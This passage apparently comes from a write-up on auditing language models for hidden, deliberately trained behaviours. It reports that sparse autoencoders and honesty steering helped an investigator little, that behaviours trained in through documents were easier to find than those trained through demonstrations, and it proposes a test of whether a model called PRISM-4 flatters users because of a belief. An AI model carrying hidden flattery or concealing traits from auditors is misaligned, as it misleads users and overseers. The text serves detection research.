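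Tools for examining the model's activations helped less. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable features, added little, and steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Honesty steering had improved the misaligned Llama model's behaviour, but a vector that improves answers in one setting evidently does not always expose a hidden behaviour in another.

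The investigator found behaviours more easily in models trained on documents than in those trained on demonstrations. This may be because the documents taught the model that PRISM-4 flatters its users, and the model combined this with a general disposition to act as the character in its prompt. In Hume's terms, a belief would be directing an existing desire. An engineer could test this by training the model on documents that retract the claim about PRISM-4. If the model stopped flattering users but still played other characters as well as before, the flattery would have come from a belief about PRISM-4 rather than an aim to flatter. A model trained on demonstrations may have no such belief to correct.
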